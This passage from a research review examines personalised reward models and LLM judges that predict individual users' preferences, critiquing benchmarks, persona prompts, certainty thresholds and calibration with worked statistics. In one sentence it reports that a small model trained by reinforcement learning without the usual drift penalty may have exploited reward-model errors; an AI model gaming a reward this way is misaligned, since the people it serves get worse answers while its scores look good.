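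So the damage seems to come from training on P-SOUPS rather than from fitting the model to individuals. The dataset rewards qualities such as a particular style or level of expertise. The pooled model also had to learn from contradictory labels, which may have made the damage worse. The loss still matters to a developer who could instead leave the general reward model unchanged, because after training, a separate model preferred the wrong response in 18% of the safety pairs, up from 8%.

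On TL;DR, the separate models' safety and reasoning scores hardly changed, but neither did their accuracy at predicting the annotators' choices. The study therefore doesn't show how far those scores would fall if the models did become better at predicting real people's choices. It also tested only the reward models, so it's unclear how much less safe a chatbot trained with them would be.

### Real users and their later conversations

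Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from the choices of 854 real people, 131 from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. In the benchmark, the median Chatbot Arena user supplied 7 preference pairs and the median PRISM participant supplied 22.

The researchers used half of the people for testing. For each test user, a method could learn from the first 70% of their conversations and had to predict their choices in the rest. The benchmark therefore tests methods on new users and new prompts, with realistic amounts of data.

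Before this, the researchers removed everyone with fewer than five pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini remove prompts on which reasonable people wouldn't disagree, such as a request to sort numbers. They then ran five language models as judges and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed, which they considered either too obvious or the result of a mistaken or insincere vote. Only 4% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 24% of the PRISM pairs remained. Scores are therefore lower than on everyday prompts, particularly for language-model judges, because the filter removed the pairs that are easiest for them.

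The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The 95% margins of error are about 4 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1 to 2 on PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no personal data | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with a SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Pluralistic alignment (PAL) | 56.7% | 54.2% |
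| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Reward model with a SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled reward model beat GPO, VPL and PAL by at least 11 points on Chatbot Arena and 6 on PRISM. But the comparison is uneven, because the pooled model doesn't need a history for each person and so could train on the unfiltered data, which includes tens of thousands of pairs. The training portion of the filtered benchmark contains only 23 Chatbot Arena users and 280 PRISM users. Barreto and colleagues' formula suggests that 23 people are very few for learning how tastes vary.

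The result is still useful to a developer who has plenty of labels from many people but only a few from each, because it gives them the pooled model as a baseline to beat. The pooled model also allows a fairer test of personal data, because the last two rows of the table differ mainly in whether the reward model received a persona and examples. Adding them gained 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and lost 1.6 on PRISM. With Llama-3.3-70B, the best version with a persona gained 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are within the margins of error and mainly recommend SynthesizeMe for language-model judges. The Chatbot Arena margins are wide enough to hide a real gain of a few points.

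### A benchmark that withholds the user's profile

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a different benchmark with a confusingly similar name. It contains 2,830 preference pairs, one for each user, in three areas: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with a detailed account of what the person needs. According to *P-GenRM*, language models extracted criteria from these accounts and human annotators checked the criteria. The average question has about five criteria.

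Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write two responses to each question, one to meet the criteria and one to avoid them. They treated the first as the response the user would prefer, though the users never saw either one. The labels therefore come from how the researchers generated the responses, not from users' own choices or guesses about what they would choose.

In the main test, the models saw only the question and the two responses, without the user's profile or criteria. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 75% across all three subjects, and its 75.94% on the lifestyle questions is the best result in the abstract. If personal criteria had nothing to do with general quality, every model would score about 50%, so the 75% measures how far the two overlap. The abstract instead presents the 75.94% as evidence that leading models struggle with personalization.

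Ma and colleagues explain the overlap similarly. In one of their examples, the user's criteria include communicating with a supervisor, which is sensible advice for almost anyone with a problem at work. The responses also differed somewhat in general quality, although the paper describes them as equivalent. Human annotators rated the preferred responses 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness in all three subjects.

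Wording may also partly reveal which response is preferred. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and it picked the preferred response 61–65% of the time. They regard this as too low to be a reliable shortcut, but it is well above chance and similar to the scores of many of the personalised models, though the classifier had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark. However, paraphrasing every response changed the personalised models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

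The researchers tested five models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B: GPO, VPL, PAL, SynthesizeMe and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The models scored between 49% and 68% in the main test. These scores are weak evidence of how well the original methods work, because those methods infer a person's tastes from several of their past choices. The benchmark has only one pair per user, so the researchers had to adapt the methods to work without past choices. PAL, for example, normally learns a set of weights for each person, but here a network had to predict them from text.

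### What happened when models received the profile

A profile in this benchmark consists of ten of the user's earlier questions, each with an account of what the user needed. Adding the profile to the input made general reward models less accurate, probably because they had not been trained to use it. Ma and colleagues then trained a planner, a language model that reads the question and the profile and predicts the user's criteria. Giving the reward models these predicted criteria instead of the raw profile restored the lost accuracy and often raised their scores above the original ones.

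They also trained the five personalised models with and without a summary of the user, on two sizes of Llama. The summary improved 12 of the 15 results with the 8-billion-parameter version, but only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter version. The largest gain with the 8-billion-parameter version was PAL's rise from 49% to 57% on lifestyle questions. The best fine-tuned model in every subject was a 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without the summary, which scored 69–71%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the summary's effect, because the appendix describes the Bradley-Terry model as receiving some user context even without the summary.

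Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when given the profile and the true criteria. This confirms that the labels are consistent with the criteria and that most of the difficulty is in working out what the user needs. But the model had also written the responses from the same criteria, so the score doesn't show that users would have chosen the same responses.

Checking a response against a list is also much easier than judging personalisation without one. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict human ratings of personalised responses, but the rank correlation between predictions and ratings was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used as judges, did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper concludes that the best judge would be the user.

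### Whether benchmark scores predict better responses

A reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses. Ma and colleagues tested whether six general, non-personalised reward models did this. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses written by a small language model. In another, the researchers used each reward model to train the small model by reinforcement learning. A larger language model then scored the responses against the user's criteria. Without any reward model, the small model's average score was 0.136.

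| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score after best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and final scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of practical results because the corresponding correlations for PersonalRewardBench were between 0.03 and 0.14. However, with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that the ranking is robust because they measured each model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject,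 but this makes each accuracy figure more precise without adding models to the comparison.

The benchmark identified the best reward model, but the one it ranked last came second in both practical tests. Two reward models with accuracies of about 66% and 67% made the small model worse at meeting users' needs than before training. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have allowed the small model to exploit errors in the reward models. The results might therefore be better under ordinary training.

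*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is selecting a suitable response rather than writing one. When the evaluation metric itself picked the best of N responses, its pick got closer to the user's own reference text as N grew, but a leading reward model failed to find these well-matched responses. The metric has an unfair advantage because it compares each response with the reference text, so its pick cannot get worse as N grows. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary language model often writes something suitable, which a better personalised reward model could find. The search also takes a lot of compute, since scoring the responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much as writing them.

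### Does each person have their own ranking of chatbots?

Carla might also want to know which chatbot suits her best. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They based each ranking on that user's votes alone and compared it with the ranking from everybody's votes.

They did this with two rating systems. Elo, which comes from chess, updates the ratings after each vote. If model A beats model B, A's rating rises by

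32 × (1 − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

and B's falls by the same amount. E is the probability of A winning that the ratings implied beforehand, so an unexpected win changes them more. The other system, Bradley-Terry, fits the ratings to all the votes at once. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, Chatbot Arena began with Elo and moved to Bradley-Terry because it is statistically sounder.

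The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most users. But a personal ranking based on few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste.

A rough calculation shows by how much. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, so suppose they cast 59 votes. Each vote involves two of the 20 models, so each model appears about six times. Suppose every user has exactly the same preferences, and let a model's true win rate be its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. If the researcher ranks the models by the share of votes they win, the expected correlation with the true win rates is about

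√(V / (V + S/n))

where V is the variance of the true win rates, S is the average of w(1 − w) over the models' win rates w, and n is the number of times each model appears. The answer depends on how much the models differ in quality.

| True win rates, spread evenly | User with 25 votes | User with 59 votes |
|---|---|---|
| From 35% to 65% | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| From 25% to 75% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| From 15% to 85% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

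So even identical users' personal rankings would look quite different from the overall one. Noise alone could produce the observed correlation of 0.43. If the win rates run from 25% to 75% and everyone casts 59 votes, dividing 0.43 by 0.61 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the correlation without noise. The estimate is about 0.6 with the widest spread of win rates and close to 1 with the narrowest. It would be higher for most users, because a few people with up to 380 prompts raise the average number of votes. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it ignores ties and assumes that all models appear equally often, but the small number of votes per user could easily explain most of the apparent disagreement.

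The Bradley-Terry result is harder to explain by differences in taste, because both correlations come from the same votes. If Elo can recover part of the overall ranking from a user's votes, those votes contain information about that ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each person's ratings towards the aggregate. But they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, starting every model at the same rating. With few votes, the ratings stay close to this equal start, which doesn't favour the overall order.

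A more likely explanation is that Bradley-Terry works badly with so little data. It has to estimate 19 differences in strength from as few as 25 votes. If a model wins every vote it appears in, its best-fitting strength is infinite. A model of average quality that appears three times has a 25% chance of winning or losing all three. Bradley-Terry has an advantage on the full leaderboard, where each model has far more votes.

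Splitting each person's votes in half would be a better test. If Carla has her own ranking, the rankings from her two halves should resemble each other more than they resemble rankings from equally small samples of other people's votes. Another option is to simulate votes from the overall ranking, with the same number of votes per user, and measure the resulting correlation. The paper's main text reports neither check. Its bootstrap intervals measure uncertainty in the average correlation across users, not the noise in each user's ranking.

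Stable differences between people's rankings could also come from what they ask rather than what they like. If Anna mostly asks for code and Carla for stories, they might rank the models differently overall but agree on which writes the best code. A leaderboard for each type of task would then serve them both.

Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and writing style of a user's prompts helped predict that user's ratings of the models. Using them reduced the prediction error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry ratings, compared with predicting the average ratings for every user. The improvement is probably overstated, because they measured it on only 18 users and chose the design of their prediction models by the error on those same users.

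## Asking an LLM to judge on a person's behalf

A first-person label is a judgment by the person whose preference a model is meant to predict. Collecting such labels is slow and expensive. When Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants to compare four chatbots, the participants spent 52 minutes on average and earned £12 an hour, so pay alone came to about £5,500. If a developer then changes one of the chatbots, the participants have to come back again to judge its new responses.

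A personal judge could avoid this, because the developer can ask it about Carla's preferences as often as needed. By 2024, several papers on personalisation relied on such judges, often without checking them against the people they stood in for. Zheng and colleagues had checked GPT-4's judgments against those of human experts, but their questions included only simple roles, such as a doctor. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared personal judges' answers with those real people gave themselves.

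### One judgment, step by step

To predict whether a PRISM participant such as Carla preferred response A or B, the researchers did the following:

1. They gave the model a persona with nine facts: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion.
2. They added her question and the two responses, in random order.
3. They instructed the model to choose the response she would most likely prefer.
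4. They had the model state how sure it was, as a number from 1 to 100. This number is its verbal certainty.
5. They compared the model's choice with her own label.

The instructions define certainty by the evidence the persona contains about the choice. A certainty of 1 to 20 means little or no evidence, and 81 to 100 means direct and decisive evidence. The number is therefore not a probability. A certainty of 50 means "clear and convincing evidence", even though a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The prompt ends where the model must fill in its choice, so the models had to answer before writing out any reasoning.

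The researchers left out PRISM pairs whose scores were within 10 points of each other, treating them as ties. They also removed refusals, which people usually dislike, and responses the judge model had written. The remaining pairs probably had clearer winners than a typical pair of chatbot responses.

### The easiest task isn't about preferences

The study covered four datasets and four models. The published version and the June 2024 preprint report the same accuracy figures. "GPT-4" in both refers to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

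| Dataset | What the judge has to identify | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which text the person wrote | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response the person preferred | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | Which survey answer the person gave | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which essay the person wrote | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

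Random guessing would score 50% on each task. GPT-4's average was 72.5%, but without Personal Reddit it falls to 65%.

Personal Reddit was built to test whether models can infer facts about anonymous authors from their writing. Someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school was probably a teenager around 1990. The judge saw one text by the person the persona described and another, answering a different question, by someone with a similar persona. If the persona says that the person lives in Portugal and one text complains about Lisbon's trams, the judge only has to match that text to the persona. Dong, Hu and Collier acknowledge that this is closer to checking whether one text follows from another than to personalisation.

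In Empathic Conversations, people wrote essays in response to upsetting news articles. The persona included personality test scores, but most people react similarly to such articles, so the persona may not distinguish one author from another.

Only PRISM tests whether a judge can predict someone's choice between chatbot responses. Most of GPT-4's success there didn't require a persona, since it scored 68.5% without one. It scored 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on Empathic Conversations, also without a persona. Adding a persona appears to have raised scores by between 4 and 9 points.

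Even this may overstate the persona's contribution. The paper attributes the comparison to Command R+, but the scores with a persona are identical to GPT-4's in the main results. If the scores without a persona are from Command R+, the comparison mixes the effect of the persona with the difference between the two models. Using Command R+'s own scores with a persona instead gives gains of only 3.5 to 4.3 points.

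The OpinionQA score also lacks a demanding baseline. The researchers used one two-choice question from each of 15 topics, with about 200 respondents per question. They compared the judge with random guessing, not with always choosing the more popular answer. If the typical question divided people 65% to 35%, that rule would have beaten every judge in the table.

### When the persona lacks the answer

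Dong, Hu and Collier attribute much of the judges' poor performance to persona sparsity, which means that a persona lacks the information needed to predict a particular judgment. Knowing that someone is a doctor says little about what they like to drink. Even a long persona can be sparse. Carla's might include several pages about her job, family and politics without mentioning that she reads chatbot answers on her phone and hates to scroll.

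Persona sparsity is different from inconsistency. Carla may choose the short answer every time, so a model with the right facts could predict her choices perfectly, but a judge given only her age and religion would have to guess. A person's statements about themselves may not supply the right facts either. *Drift* (2025) points out that the profiles in PRISM are not guaranteed to match the preferences people acted on when they rated responses.

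The researchers removed facts from the persona to test the effect of a less detailed one. The table shows GPT-4's results on OpinionQA. The accuracies for single facts come from the published counts, because the percentages printed beside them don't match.

| Persona | Accuracy | Judgments with high certainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | Not reported |
| Location only | 58% | 0 |
| Ethnicity only | 58% | 21 |
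| Education only | 58% | 26 |
| Location, ethnicity and education | 61% | 239 |
| All ten facts, including party and ideology | 63% | 480 |

A single fact about the person was hardly better than none, and GPT-4 rarely reported high certainty (a score of 80 or more) when it had only one. A developer would want this behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model can detect when it lacks information. The prompt instructed it to give a low number when the persona contained little evidence, so a model could comply just by giving low numbers to short personas. A better test is whether its high-certainty judgments are more often correct.

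### Why a tie option didn't help

The researchers also gave the judge a third option, a tie, in place of the certainty score. They tested this only on PRISM and Empathic Conversations, because the other two datasets have no labels for ties. About 20% of the pairs were ties. On Empathic Conversations, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 41.7%. Random guessing among three options would score 33%.

Dong, Hu and Collier's explanation is that the models rarely chose a tie. A judge that never chooses a tie gets every real tie wrong. If GPT-4 never chose one and did equally well on the other pairs, its accuracy on Empathic Conversations would fall to about 47%. But the explanation doesn't fit GPT-4's results on PRISM, where its accuracy barely changed, from 72.8% to 72.7%. It would have scored about 58% there if it hadn't recognised any ties.

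A tie is a poor way to express doubt. It means that Carla likes the two responses equally, but a judge with a sparse persona may not know which one she prefers even when her preference is strong. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), whose method also uses the person's past judgments, first has the model predict whether the person has a preference and, if so, uses a second prompt to have it predict which response they prefer. Unlike a tie option, a certainty score also lets the developer choose afterwards how sure the judge must be.

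### Trading coverage for accuracy

Dong, Hu and Collier set the threshold at 80. On OpinionQA, this divides GPT-4's 3,015 judgments as follows.

| Judgments | Number | Share of total | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of 80 or more | 480 | 16% | 80.4% |
| Certainty below 80 | 2,535 | 84% | 60.2% |
| All | 3,015 | 100% | 63.4% |

The threshold doesn't make the judge any better at predicting people. It separates the judgments that are more likely to be right from the rest, and the overall accuracy is still the weighted average of the two groups:

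0.16 × 80.4% + 0.84 × 60.2% ≈ 63.4%

Keeping only the high-certainty judgments raises accuracy by 17 points but discards 84% of all judgments, including about 80% of the correct ones. Collecting 1,000 high-certainty judgments would take about 6,300 attempts. Accuracy was 96% for certainties around 90 or above, but the published figures imply that these made up only 1% or 2% of the total.

If the developer has people label the remaining cases, the judge saves about one human label in six, but a fifth of its labels are wrong. If the developer leaves the remaining cases out of the evaluation, the result may be biased, because the cases that are easy for a judge aren't a random sample. On OpinionQA, the easy cases may well be political questions answered by committed partisans, since the persona includes party and ideology.

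Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer chatbot X or chatbot Y. The 16% of people with the most informative personas prefer X 80% of the time, while the others prefer it only 45% of the time. Overall, X wins 51% of comparisons, which is nearly a draw. An evaluation restricted to the first group, the easy cases, would report an 80% win rate even if the judge predicted every preference correctly. Dong, Hu and Collier recommend that evaluators prioritize high-certainty cases, but this makes sense only if those cases resemble the ones left out.

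Using all the judgments has a different cost. Suppose people prefer X 60% of the time and the judge is right 63.4% of the time, with errors that are equally likely in either direction. The judge would then report a win rate of

0.6 × 0.634 + 0.4 × 0.366 ≈ 53%

The lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to about 2.7, so detecting it takes roughly 14 times as many comparisons. That may be affordable when a comparison costs a fraction of a penny. But more comparisons won't remove the bias if the judge's errors all favour the same chatbot, for example because that chatbot writes longer answers.

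A threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. The table shows the results for all four models on OpinionQA at a threshold of 80.

| Model | High-certainty judgments | Correct at high certainty | Correct at low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 480 | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,366 | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,890 | 57% | 57% |
| Command R+ | 2 | 100% | 62% |

GPT-3.5 gave nearly every judgment a high certainty score, and its scores didn't help distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. Command R+ hardly ever gave a score as high as 80. GPT-4's scores didn't help on Personal Reddit either, where its high-certainty judgments were slightly less accurate than its others (94.2% compared with 95.0%). A developer therefore needs some first-person labels to choose a threshold, and has to choose again for each new model or task.

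### Certainty about the person or about the response

GPT-4's high-certainty judgments on PRISM were about 90% correct, but this may not show that it could distinguish informative personas from uninformative ones. In a test in the preprint where the persona included only the person's religion, GPT-4 still gave 92 judgments a certainty of 80 or more, compared with 120 for the full persona, and 81 of the 92 (88%) were correct. Its overall accuracy was 73% with either persona.

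A person's religion rarely reveals which of two short chatbot answers they would rate higher. A more likely explanation, which the preprint also gives, is that one answer was often so much better that almost anyone would prefer it. The judge could then be certain and right about Carla without knowing anything about her, as a pooled reward model can be.

The published version of the paper replaces this test with three others, and their results don't fit the explanation well. With only location, ethnicity or education in the persona, no PRISM judgment reached a certainty of 80, and overall accuracy was between 59% and 61%, lower than the 68.5% without any persona. If the better response is obvious whatever the persona contains, it should be just as obvious to a judge that knows only someone's education. An irrelevant fact may have distracted the model from the quality of the responses, but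 the tests may also have differed in some other way, since they include 818 to 860 judgments instead of 991. An appendix still says that certainty on PRISM barely changes with fewer facts because the responses differ so much in quality, which the new results contradict.

The PRISM results don't establish whether high certainty reflects the person or the response. Swapping the personas would test this. A researcher would give the judge Anna's persona, ask it about Carla's pairs, and compare its accuracy with that of a judge given Carla's persona. If the two were equally accurate on the high-certainty pairs, the persona would be adding nothing to those judgments.

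OpinionQA is less vulnerable to this objection, because a survey answer isn't better or worse written than its alternative. But an answer's popularity could have a similar effect. If 85% of people gave the same answer to one of the 15 questions, a judge could choose that answer for every respondent with high certainty and usually be right. Comparing the high-certainty judgments with the majority answer to each question would show how much the persona added.

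### Other people do no better

Before language models could act as judges, researchers who couldn't ask a person often asked someone else to guess what that person would prefer. This guess is called a third-person label. Dong, Hu and Collier recruited 30 US annotators to do the same task as the model on 300 OpinionQA cases, with three annotators per case. The annotators read the persona, guessed the person's answer and rated their own certainty.

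| Judge | Correct overall | Correct at high certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 79.2% (38 of 48) |
| Majority vote of three annotators | 63.3% | 71.4% (30 of 42) |
| Individual annotators | 59.6% | 64.4% (94 of 146) |

GPT-4 and the majority vote were about equally accurate overall. The paper also concludes that GPT-4 surpasses humans when it is certain, but this rests on 48 judgments by the model and 42 by the annotators. The difference is 7.7 percentage points, and its standard error is

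√(0.792 × 0.208 / 48 + 0.714 × 0.286 / 42) ≈ 0.091

or 9.1 points. The difference is smaller than its own standard error, and a 95% interval runs from about −10 to +26 points. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4 being much better than the majority vote, or somewhat worse.

GPT-4 leads individual annotators by 14.8 points. The paper reports GPT-4's score in this comparison as 114 correct out of 144, but these are the same 48 judgments counted three times, once for each annotator. With GPT-4's judgments counted only once, the lead is about two standard errors, and the real uncertainty is larger because the annotators' 146 judgments include several on the same case. The model and the annotators could also be certain about different cases, so one of them may have had easier ones. A fairer comparison would score both on the same cases.

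Two annotators who read the same persona chose the same answer only 59.7% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement. This suggests that the persona seldom pointed clearly to an answer, although the paper calls the consistency reasonably high. It could also explain why GPT-4 and the annotators scored similarly. Matching third-person labels is therefore weak evidence that a personal judge works, because the developer may be comparing one set of guesses with another.

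### Later tests of personal judges

Kirk and colleagues published the closest later test in 2026, though they also used GPT-4o. Returning participants talked to four chatbots based on Llama models and ranked the conversations. One chatbot was an ordinary Llama model, one had a description of the user in its prompt, and two were trained further on PRISM ratings, one using pooled ratings and the other adapted to the individual. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's four transcripts in random order and asked it to rank them on that person's behalf. Its persona included demographics, a description of the person's values and the person's own account of how an AI should behave.

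GPT-4o picked the person's favourite in 40.1% of 1,855 trials, against 25% for random guessing. To see how well it could have done, the researchers converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant had given directly. The two rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of trials. Participants gave both sets of answers in the same sitting, so this figure measures people's consistency between two ways of answering, not over time.

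The full rankings allow a rough comparison with the earlier results on pairs. Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's average τ of 0.22 means it ordered about 61% of pairs correctly, and the participants' average of 0.57 corresponds to about 79%. GPT-4 had scored 72.8% on the original PRISM pairs with a much thinner persona, but those responses came from 21 models. The new chatbots shared similar base models, so the judge may have had fewer obvious differences in quality to use. The transcripts were also longer, which could have made the task harder.

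GPT-4o's rankings appeared much closer to people's when averaged over everyone. The chatbot strengths implied by its rankings correlated at 0.99 with those implied by people's rankings. But a high correlation is easy to obtain with only four chatbots, and GPT-4o reversed the top two, placing the chatbot trained on pooled ratings above the one adapted to the individual. People had preferred these two almost equally, so the error isn't large, but it affects the comparison that is central to a study of personalisation.

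The order of presentation affected GPT-4o much more than it affected people. It ranked the first transcript best in 33.8% of trials and the last transcript best in 15.0%, while people's choices ranged only from 23.2% to 28.6% across the four positions. GPT-4o did worse when it also held the conversations in the person's place. It picked the person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, and ranked the first chatbot best in 44.9% of trials and the last chatbot best in 7.2%. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring one chatbot on average, but it doesn't correct the individual judgments.

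Tests of newer models leave out part of the task. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67–74% across the three subjects and GPT-5.1 scored 65–71%, but neither model received a user profile, and the labels weren't first-person. Park and colleagues' survey results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that sparse personas still limit a current model, at least when the personas contain only demographics.

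### When a demographic persona makes the judge worse

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found that a judge given a thin persona often doesn't ignore the facts that don't help, so such a persona may do harm. They had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. Several annotators of known gender, age, race and education had also rated each text.

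The researchers compared distributions of ratings on a five-point scale instead of single answers. For one Reddit comment, two men chose the second-mildest rating and two chose the middle one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a man's profile in its prompt gave the five ratings probabilities of 12%, 46%, 28%, 13% and 1%. Turning the model's distribution into the men's requires moving probability by an average of 0.35 steps. The largest possible move is 4 steps, so the model's score is 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91. The researchers measured how much this score changed when they added the profile.

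For instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, the average change was close to zero, but the effects differed by group. Profiles moved the models slightly towards the ratings of White annotators and men, and away from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest drop was on offensiveness, where a Black annotator's profile lowered the match with Black annotators' real ratings by 0.074.

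The models' exaggeration of group differences explains part of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but giving the models a Black person's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The profiles mostly raised ratings regardless of how the group differed from the average. On politeness, this sometimes brought the models' ratings closer to the group's, because they had started too low. An evaluator could easily mistake that improvement for evidence that the models had captured the group's views.

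Larger models generally matched the annotators better, but Occhipinti and colleagues found no relationship between a model's size and how much it gained from a profile. Models given no profile matched White and college-educated annotators best, so leaving the profile out isn't neutral either. These results are about groups and don't measure how well a judge predicts an individual. But they show that a judge given only Carla's demographics can match the people who share those demographics less well than a judge given nothing.

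### Calibrating the judge

The researchers chose the threshold of 80 themselves. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a method by Jung and colleagues for choosing a threshold from data. The developer collects a calibration set of human-labelled pairs and counts the judge's errors above each possible threshold. The developer then uses these counts to calculate an upper bound on the error rate for new pairs, and accepts a threshold only if the bound is low enough.

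The OpinionQA results show that a small calibration set gives a loose bound on the error rate. GPT-4 made 95 errors in its 480 high-certainty judgments (20%), and the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 23%. In the smaller comparison with human annotators, it made 10 errors in 48 (21%), but the bound rises to about 33%, so the developer could count on an accuracy of only about 67%.

These bounds assume that the labelled pairs are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones. Hundreds of answers to 15 questions aren't independent, so the real bound for OpinionQA would be higher. Even a valid bound covers only the average over everyone, not Carla in particular.

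Jung and colleagues' measure of confidence creates another difficulty for personal judges. The measure comes from prompting the model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and combining the predictions. This works for predicting what people in general would choose, since disagreement among the simulated annotators suggests that real people would disagree too. But one person can be sure which of two options they prefer even when people in general are evenly split.

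*Judging with Confidence* (2025) likewise calibrates judges to the distribution of human preferences instead of a single correct answer. Like a pooled reward model, such a judge can predict the crowd's preferences accurately and still be wrong about Carla's. A personal judge is calibrated only if its probabilities match how often the particular people it judges for make the predicted choice, and checking this requires first-person labels.

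The stated confidence of newer judges also needs checking. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly exceeds their accuracy, and proposes combining several judges to reduce this. Combining judges can help if their errors differ, but it can't supply a fact missing from the persona, and judges that share a stereotype may confidently agree on the wrong answer.

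Another approach is to correct the estimates made from an imperfect judge's ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) aims to produce valid estimates from persona ratings this way, which would suit a developer who wants to know how people in general rate a chatbot. But in its PRISM experiment, a language model generated both the persona ratings and the "human" ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction works with the participants' own ratings.

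## Giving the judge a person's own past judgments and reasons

When a persona has too little detail to show how someone will choose, the person's past choices are a better source. If Carla chose a brief answer over a thorough one in eight cases, those choices are direct evidence about what she will choose in a ninth. A developer can put the eight cases directly in the judge's prompt, or first have a model turn them into written criteria, similar to the profiles that Ryan and colleagues gave to reward models.

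### Labels, mouse movements and spoken reasons

*PERSONAJUDGE*, by Zeyu He and colleagues, tests the first approach. (It is unrelated to the similarly named method in which two versions of a model write a response together.) The researchers recruited 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot responses. The annotators chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in the other, or answered "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, and ten people did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments.

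The software logged every click, scroll, pause and mouse movement. Afterwards, annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. For each person, the researchers set aside 60 judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. They put one, two, four or eight examples in the prompt, with or without the interface log and the spoken reasons. The table shows how often the judge predicted the person's exact label. Each figure is an average over four models from 2024 and 2025 and, where the prompt included examples, over the different numbers of examples. Random guessing would score 33%.

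| Personal data in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labels and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Labels, interface log and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Labels and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Including the person's reasons in the prompt helped the judge, but including the interface log made it worse, even when the prompt also contained reasons. The log was a long list of raw events, so a short summary, such as how long the person spent on each response, might work better.

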